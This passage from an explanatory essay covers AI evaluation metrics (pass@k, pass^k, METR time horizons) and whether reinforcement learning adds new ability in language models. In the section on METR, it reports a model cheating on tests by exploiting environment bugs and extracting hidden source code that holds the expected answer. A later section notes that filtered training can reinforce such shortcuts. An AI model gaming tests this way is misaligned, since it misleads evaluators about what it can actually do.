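pass^k = E[pᵏ]

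where E is the average over tasks. With one attempt, all three are equal. For a given average, the two models in the table are the extremes: no model can have a lower pass@k or a higher pass^k than the first, or a higher pass@k or a lower pass^k than the second.

Real models fall in between, because some tasks are harder for them than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced the HumanEval benchmark of 164 programming problems, gives three example problems that Codex solved on 90%, 17% and 0.5% of its attempts. Across those three problems, Codex's average is 36%, its pass@100 is about 80% and its pass^10 is about 12%.

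The right measure depends on the use. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the one that works, so pass@100 is a reasonable guide. That isn't possible for an airline whose chatbot rebooks thousands of passengers. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which a model uses software tools to serve simulated airline and shop customers, introduced pass^k for this kind of work. The request and the customer database are the same on every attempt, and only the conversation varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) chose τ-bench to study reliability partly because mistakes can build up over a long conversation, and partly because models fail in realistic ways, such as giving wrong information or breaking company policy.

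*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, also divides pass^3 by the average. This ratio is the chance that, after a model succeeds at a task once, its next two attempts at the same task also succeed. It is 1 for the first model in the table and 0.25 for the second. A model that solves only one task in a hundred also gets 1 if it solves that task every time, so the ratio means little without the average.

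Repeating a test doesn't always make the average more precise. If the test has 100 tasks drawn from a larger pool, ten attempts per task give the second model's average a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The first model gets the same result on each task every time, so its standard error stays at 5 points unless more tasks are added.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and record whether any is right, but the result is noisy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* instead made a larger number of attempts, n, counted the correct ones, c, and used the formula

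pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 20 attempts, of which 2 are correct, there are 15,504 possible groups of five, and 8,568 of them contain no correct attempt. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 0.553, or 0.447.

Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the shortcut 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives only 0.410. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the 20 and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can count more than once. For example, when n and k are both five and one attempt is correct, the first formula gives 1 because the five attempts include a correct one, while the shortcut gives 0.67.

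The matching formula for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With 18 of 20 attempts correct, pass^5 is 0.553, while raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.590. On average, the shortcut of treating the observed rate as the true one underestimates a model's peak performance and overestimates its reliability.

Neither formula works when k is larger than n. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that evaluators often want results for more attempts per problem than are practical to run, so they have to extrapolate. This is risky for tasks that a model has never solved. A model with a success rate of one in 1,000 has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 attempts will usually not distinguish it from a model that can never succeed. In 10,000 attempts, though, the first model would almost certainly succeed at least once.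 A forecast for large k therefore depends heavily on the assumptions made about tasks with no successes so far.

The best temperature also depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which matters more than avoiding mistakes when only one of 100 attempts has to work. An evaluator who reports both scores at a single temperature will probably understate one of them.

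### Finding a right answer and picking it

Using pass@k means assuming that someone or something can recognise the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates coverage from precision. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is right, which is the same as pass@k for pass-or-fail tasks. Precision is how often the right attempts can be identified among the others.

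In best-of-n, a selector rates n outputs and the evaluator scores only the one with the highest rating. In a majority vote, the evaluator scores the most common final answer. Neither score can exceed coverage for the same attempts, and both can be much lower. In the earlier chess position, 40% of players find the right move but slightly more make the same blunder. Ten attempts by a model that matches those players include the right move 99.4% of the time, but a majority vote over many attempts nearly always picks the blunder.

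Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, shows how much the selection method matters. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. When the researchers generated 100 programs per problem and kept the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%. When they used the benchmark's own tests to pick the program, it solved 77.5%. Correct programs were therefore often among the 100, but selecting by log-probability missed most of the possible improvement.

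Brown and colleagues studied how coverage grows, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and feature requests from software projects, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one. In many of their experiments, coverage c roughly followed

c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ)

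with a and b fitted to the data. A curve through the two SWE-bench results has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21, and would reach about 65% at 1,000 attempts. The returns diminish because the easy tasks are soon solved and only the hard ones remain. Brown and colleagues describe the formula as less exact than the well-known ones for training, and it fitted poorly on some formal proofs.

The software tasks came with tests to identify working solutions. The same study also used 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with no automatic check on the answers. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, from 82.9% to 98.4%. The researchers tried choosing a final answer by majority voting and with a reward model, which is trained to rate answers. The largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts,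 that method chose a right answer for only about 42% of the problems where at least one attempt was right.

These are old models, and a better reward model might have found more of the correct answers. Majority voting would still discard correct answers that the model rarely gives, just as it discards rare good moves in chess.

### Lucky guesses and faulty tests

Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, since 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94. The average accuracy of those guesses is still 25%, and their pass^10 is about one in a million. A high pass@k is impressive only if it is well above what guessing would achieve with the same number of attempts.

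Lucky guesses can also raise scores on open-ended questions. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 99, a random guesser is almost certain to hit it within 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Some of that increase probably comes from lucky guesses, since competition problems often have short numerical answers.

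Brown and colleagues checked for this in a stronger model, Llama 3 8B. They read 105 of its solutions that had reached the right answer to grade-school word problems, and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. On problems the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, and three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. This suggests that fairly rare successes on easy problems usually come from valid reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about successes that occur once in several thousand attempts, which account for much of the coverage at very large k. Researchers who use pass@k to judge whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities face the same difficulty.

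Faulty tests cause similar trouble in programming. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the tasks had tests that could give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. Errors that let wrong programs pass matter more as the number of attempts grows. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 wrong programs will pass.

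### The best of many graded outputs

Essays, designs and research ideas are usually better or worse rather than right or wrong. The natural measure of their peak quality is the expected maximum, which is the average score of the best of n outputs. If F(x) is the probability that one output scores x or less, the probability that all n do is F(x)ⁿ. The probability that at least one scores above x is then 1 − F(x)ⁿ, which is pass@n, counting scores above x as passes.

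If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected maximum = μ + σ·eₙ

where eₙ depends only on the number of outputs. It is 0 for one output, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

Suppose a model's stories have a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A group of human writers each write one story, and those stories have a mean score of 45 and a standard deviation of 20.

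| Number of stories | Best story by the model | Best story by the people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 75.8 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 95.2 |

The model's stories score higher on average, but if each side writes two or more, the people's best story is expected to score higher than the model's best. With 100 stories each, the expected gap is 20 points. The model would need to write roughly 200,000 stories for its best to be expected to match the best of the people's 100. Comparing averages therefore doesn't show which of them produces the best work.

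The table assumes that the selector always recognises the best story. If the selector's ratings have a correlation of r with the true scores, and both are normally distributed, the gain from choosing shrinks to r·σ·eₙ. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen story out of 100 would average 62.5 for the model and 70.1 for the people. Better judgement can help more than extra attempts. Perfect selection among ten of the model's stories gives an average of 65.4, compared with 62.5 for the less accurate selection among 100.

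The normal distribution is also a strong assumption, because two sets of works can have the same mean score and standard deviation but very different numbers of exceptional works. An evaluator who has read 100 outputs has seen almost none of the upper tail that determines the best of 10,000.

### METR's time horizons

Another approach measures how hard a task can be before the success rate falls below a chosen level. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced such a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

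METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

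Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting that chance to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β).

The two horizons can be far apart. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about 1 hour at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.53. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about nine seconds, but that figure mostly shows how badly the curve extrapolates. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

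The 80% horizon is another average over tasks, so it doesn't measure reliability in the way pass^k does. An 80% success rate could mean that a model always solves four-fifths of the tasks, or that it solves each task four times out of five. METR looked at this for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In six runs at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its pass@10 on the whole group would be about 67% and its pass^10 about 33%. The true split may be less sharp, since a model that solves a task 90% of the time still has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs.

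The time horizon also doesn't directly measure how long a model can work, because models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people.

### How uncertain the horizons are

The estimates became much less precise as models improved. In its January update, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours. There were now 31 instead of 14, which was still a small number. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally. By May, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

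Other analysts have tested the method's assumptions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

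The result can depend even more on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

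| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole the same as doing the work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

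Horizons also depend on the kind of work, so a single horizon would hide large differences between tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimated that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

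Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such company data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He compared these with the roughly four hours measured on METR's tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The comparison is useful but rough, partly because his OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Experts may also work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people whom METR times, which alone could account for much of the 15-fold gap between four hours and 16 minutes.

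METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful.

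### What a claim about peak performance has to specify

Anyone can defend a vague claim about a model's best work by asking for one more attempt. To make the claim testable, its author needs to state:

- the tasks, what counts as success, how the evaluator treats cheating, and how well random guessing would do
- the number of attempts allowed, and the number actually made if the result is an extrapolation
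- the budget for each attempt in time, tokens or money
- the prompt, the temperature and the harness, meaning the software that gives the model its tools and instructions
- who or what selects the final output, and what information the selector has
- what the model is competing against, and whether its competitors get the same number of attempts and the same selector

The budget matters because attempts can differ greatly in price. In 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks with five attempts at each task, for $10.80 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model per attempt, solved 26.7% with one attempt at each task, for $51.

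The claim "This model can write a prize-winning story" leaves nearly everything on the list unspecified. In a testable version, the model would write 100 stories from a published prompt, and an editor would pick one without knowing the judges' scores. The claim would be that a panel will prefer this story to the one the same editor picks from 100 human entries. The test would still need a rule for how many judges have to agree, and enough repeated contests to rule out a lucky win.

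## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or makes existing ability more frequent

Reinforcement learning usually raises a model's average score on the kind of task it trains on, but it may improve the model's best work much less. The trained model might solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only become more likely to solve problems it already solved occasionally. In Go, reinforcement learning clearly produced new ability. The evidence for language models is mixed, partly because researchers mean different things by "new".

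### Self-play in Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017), used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and improved by playing against itself.

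Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how this worked. For each position, a neural network produces a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. Before moving, the program also searches ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. It converts the number of times the search tried each move into a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

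loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves a, and the last term discourages large weights. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss that base models also minimise. The network is therefore still an imitator, but it imitates the search instead of people. Proposition 1 does not hold it back, because its source is the network plus a search, and the two together play better than the network alone. When the network improves, the search improves too, and so does the standard that the network imitates.

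To compare this with learning from people, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves from KGS, an online Go server. This network predicted human moves better than the self-play program did, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training. The book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the eventual gap at 500 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 95% for the self-play program.

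After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that older version. It also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program of the same basic design that, unlike AlphaGo Zero, used human data. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later played previously unknown variations more often.

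Much of this strength comes from the search. The network on its own, always playing its likeliest move, had a rating of only 3,055.

Go also has two advantages that most language tasks lack. Every game of self-play has a winner and a loser, so even two weak players produce evidence about which moves are better. And a player has at most 362 options per turn, so random play sometimes wins. A program that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a valid proof. Reinforcement learning for language models therefore starts from a model that has already learned to imitate its training data, and depends on what that model can occasionally do.

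### Learning from right and wrong answers

In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The method then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

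Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often this happens. If a single answer is correct with probability p, a group of G independent answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

For groups of eight, this probability is 99% when p is one half, 8% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems the model already solves fairly often. The formula Oh and colleagues derived for this kind of training implies the same, since a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero however far the model is allowed to move from its starting point.

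But training on one problem can change the model's performance on others, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of a complete solution is one in ten billion. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 80%, that chance rises to about 11%, even though the hard problem never produced a reward. Experiments are needed to measure how much of this transfer takes place.

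### The crossing of the curves

The best-known evidence for the pessimistic view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, on six problem sets, from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems. They also tested programming and questions about images, starting from models that already had some training beyond pretraining.

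The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematical benchmark, and the same pattern appeared in programming and image questions. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate for single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

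A made-up test with 100 problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves 80 of them 30% of the time and the other 20 only 2% of the time. After training, it solves the 80 problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 20. Its average success rate rises from 24% to 72%. But with nine or more attempts per problem, the untrained model has the higher pass@k, and with 256 attempts it reaches almost 100%, while the trained model stays at 80%.

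In the accuracy data of Yue and colleagues, training moved many problems towards a success rate of 100% but also increased the number that the model never solved. On the 2024 AIME competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Part of the loss of solvable problems comes from reduced variety in the trained models' answers, but raising their temperature until their outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

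The researchers also checked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. They had both models write 16 responses to each of two AIME problems, then measured how predictable each response was to the base model, using perplexity (lower perplexity means more predictable text). The trained model's responses were about as predictable as the most predictable of the base model's own. They concluded that training had introduced no new lines of reasoning.

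That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The test covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, which can hide how unlikely a single decisive step is. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and one of them is a clever idea with a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write it.

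Even if the base model sets the limit, current training falls well short of it. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and each produced a model whose single-attempt success rate was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Better algorithms could therefore improve models a great deal without giving them new abilities.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with a version trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled version had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested, so distillation had extended the range of problems the model could solve, which reinforcement learning did not do.

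A teacher's solution contains steps that the student model would rarely or never have written, and the student has to learn every one of them. A verdict of right or wrong, by contrast, carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits on average for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. If the model always fails a problem, the verdict gives it no information about how to solve it.

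Distillation moves ability from one model to another, though, so the comparison doesn't show where the teacher got that ability. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, and its solutions may contain methods it discovered during that training or methods its base model already had and the small student lacked. A student that surpasses its own base model may also remain well below its teacher, whereas the students in weak-to-strong generalization surpass their teachers.

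### Possible, findable and new

People who say that reinforcement learning adds nothing new may mean any of three different things: that the base model could have produced the same solutions as the trained model, that it could have done so within a practical number of attempts, or that the trained model uses no new method.

The claim that the base model could have produced the solution is almost always true and therefore uninformative. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a language model sampling at a temperature of 1 has some chance of writing any text, including a proof that nobody has found. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution. Their experiments, however, used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so a few solutions may have had a probability of exactly zero only because of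 that setting.

Whether anyone can find a model's correct solution depends on how many attempts they can run. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is useful if each attempt takes little compute and a verifier can pick out the right one, but a model that succeeds once in ten billion attempts is not. Raising the success rate on a problem from one in ten billion to one in ten therefore gives the model a new ability for all practical purposes, although strictly it only makes an existing possibility more frequent.

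Reinforcement learning can also remove the need for a verifier when someone uses the model. A user with no answer key usually can't pick out a base model's rare correct answers, as in the experiments of Brown and colleagues. A trained model that gives the right answer first is therefore much more valuable than a base model with a higher pass@10,000.

Neither pass@k nor perplexity measures whether a model's method is new. A model could use a textbook technique to solve a problem it had never solved before, or use an unfamiliar method to solve an easy one. Testing for novelty requires comparing the solution with what people, or the base model, had done before. Silver and colleagues could do this for AlphaGo Zero by comparing its corner sequences with professional play. A similar comparison is possible for the new mathematical results of recent language models, but even if it finds a new method,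 it doesn't show which stage of training produced that method.

### Longer training and sounder reasoning

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they studied had too little training. A review by Cai and colleagues lists among the more optimistic results a 2025 project called ProRL, which found that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. This fits the ten-step example, since small improvements in shared skills need time to accumulate before they make a hard problem solvable. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model with more training would eventually overtake the base model. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

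Another reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely benefits more from this than a trained model that repeats the same wrong answer. Wen and colleagues (2025) judged the written reasoning as well as the answer, and found that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning.

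Guessing probably explains some of the crossing but not all of it. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. For the base model, they found at least one valid solution on 24 of 25 grade-school problems and five of six AIME problems. For the trained model, the figures were 23 of 25 and four of six. The samples are tiny, but the base model doesn't appear to have relied more on luck. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess can hardly pass a set of tests.

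### Training at the edge of what a model can solve

In their June 2026 reply, Cai and colleagues address the problem that a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. They first gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote careful solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and they trained the smaller model to imitate the solutions. Next, they used ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not impossible for the model. They repeated this cycle three times.

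Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were tested on two years of AIME and on MATH500. The table shows the average pass@256 over the three tests, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
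| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The average for ordinary training includes a gain of 14 points for Qwen3-8B and a loss of 15 for Llama, so the effect that Yue and colleagues found on every mathematical benchmark seems to depend on the model and the training set-up.

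Across all five models, there were 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem 256 times in a row. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 problems they had solved before, so failures fell to 350.

The teacher's solutions may account for most of the improvement, so this result does not show that rewards alone can extend a model's range. The paper compares the full curriculum only with ordinary reinforcement learning and with no training, so it doesn't show how well the teacher's solutions would have worked by themselves. The result is still interesting because each model saw only 60 to 103 solutions in total. These were for training problems rather than test problems, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of answers. It may have learned to check its work, since the teacher's solutions included an explicit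 check about halfway through.

Failing 256 times also does not prove that the starting model could never solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. For some of the 226 problems, training may have made rare successes more common rather than added a new ability.

The exact numbers may also be unreliable. Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so a 10-point change is three problems. The paper's main table gives Qwen2.5-7B 63.9% on MATH500 with one attempt after the curriculum, but its detailed results give 46.1%. The DeepSeek model solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, which is surprisingly poor for a model already distilled from a far stronger one. If a length limit or a formatting problem was hiding its ability, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish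 its answers properly.

### Right answers without useful reasoning

When a verifier checks only the final answer, it is also unclear whether the model has learned to reason better. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using 40 kinds of puzzle and mostly a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

The researchers tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first, and whether that reasoning is informative. For the first test, they cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives its final answer the same probability after a few words of reasoning as after all of it, the rest had little influence. For the second, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer with and without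 the original question. If GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer in both cases, the reasoning is complete enough to stand on its own.

Training generally improved accuracy, but the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks and became less informative in 17. In 18 tasks, it ended up with almost no influence. Influence and informativeness both improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. In a task about rearranging matrices, for example, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan, and the model learned to get the answer without writing out the steps.

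Yu and colleagues confirmed this by training models to answer directly, which worked about as well or better in tasks where the reasoning had become uninformative and had little influence. A little training to imitate good reasoning before reinforcement learning prevented most of the problem, and so did adding the two measures to the reward.

These measures don't test whether reasoning is valid, since a clear but mistaken argument could score well on both. The puzzles were also easy enough for a small model to solve without written steps, which is not true of a long proof. But the study weakens any argument that infers better reasoning from higher accuracy alone, including the more optimistic reading of Wen and colleagues' result.

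### Training on a model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning is one way of training a model on its own outputs. Another is to collect text a model has written and train the next model on it. The results can be very different, depending on whether anything outside the model determines which outputs are kept.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text*, trained a series of models, the first on an original collection of text and each later one on text written by the model before it. Each model predicted the original text less well than the one before, a deterioration researchers call model collapse. The models also increasingly repeated common words, and their grammar got worse. Eventually, fine-tuning them on real data worked no better than fine-tuning a network with random weights.

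Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that this happens to every language model trained this way. Each model copies the previous one slightly wrongly, and the errors accumulate because there is no fresh data to correct them. Rare content is most likely to be lost. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents a model writes, and the next model learns from 1,000 of those documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, and a model that only copied frequencies would then never mention it again. A fact that appears in 100 of every 1,000 documents is practically certain to survive.

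The proof assumes that each model learns only from its predecessor's text. This assumption doesn't hold when developers mix generated text with the original data, use text from a stronger model, or discard the bad examples. Synthetic data in Claude Opus 5.5's training is therefore no sign that the model is collapsing.

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest evidence that a system can learn only from itself without deteriorating. Its longest training run used 29 million games of self-play and no human games. The rules of Go determined who won each game, and the search found better moves than the network would have played alone. Both supplied information that was not in the network's own predictions.

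For language models, a verifier can play the same role if it is accurate enough. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability μ, the share of correct answers among those it keeps is

μ / (μ + f(1 − μ))

If the model answers correctly 20% of the time (μ = 20%) and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 5%), the share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 83%. With μ = 1% and the same verifier, it rises to only 17%. False acceptances therefore have to be rare compared with the model's successes, which is hardest to achieve on problems the model rarely solves, where new ability would matter most.

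Running the same filter again would not help much, because a model that has learned to copy the accepted answers mostly makes mistakes that the verifier accepts. These mistakes can include shortcuts that look deliberate, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden source code in METR's tests. Further progress requires a better verifier or occasional checks by people.

Training can narrow the range of what a model can do even when the verifier is perfect. The verifier rewards correct answers, but nothing in the reward preserves different ways of reaching them, or occasional success on problems the model happened not to solve during training. The fall in pass@256 showed the same weakness, and preference training can also narrow a model's output. Detecting this narrowing requires many attempts per problem, because the average score may rise while the range shrinks.

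### From small open models to frontier systems

In their main experiments, Yue and colleagues used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues used about 2,000 training problems, and the largest model Yu and colleagues studied had 7 billion parameters. These results could apply less well to the most capable current systems, which differ in several ways from the models tested.

A stronger base model solves more of the hard problems at least sometimes, so fewer groups of attempts fail completely and training has more successes to reinforce. Frontier developers can also train for much longer on many more kinds of task. Perhaps most importantly, their models often work with tools over many steps. A model that runs a program and reads the error message gains information that was in neither its training data nor its first attempt. Yue and colleagues suggest that current methods may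 be missing this kind of interaction, along with better exploration.

None of this shows that frontier training adds new ability. A larger base model also has more hidden ability for training to bring out, so a large improvement could come mostly from making rare successes common. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base models behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing the base and final models would also be uninformative on a test where the final model solves nearly everything at its first attempt, because the base model would have almost no room to score higher.

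A more useful experiment would take a large open model whose base version is also public, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and test both on problems that are still hard for them. It would save versions of the model throughout a long training run, use no solutions from a teacher model in training, and count only solutions with sound reasoning. If the trained model then solved problems that the base model failed in many thousands of attempts, rewards alone would have extended what it can solve in any realistic number of attempts. Until someone does this, the small-model results support the fairly narrow conclusion that short training on answers to mathematics and programming problems mostly makes existing successes more frequent, and sometimes makes the rarest ones disappear.

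## How evaluators elicit a model's best performance

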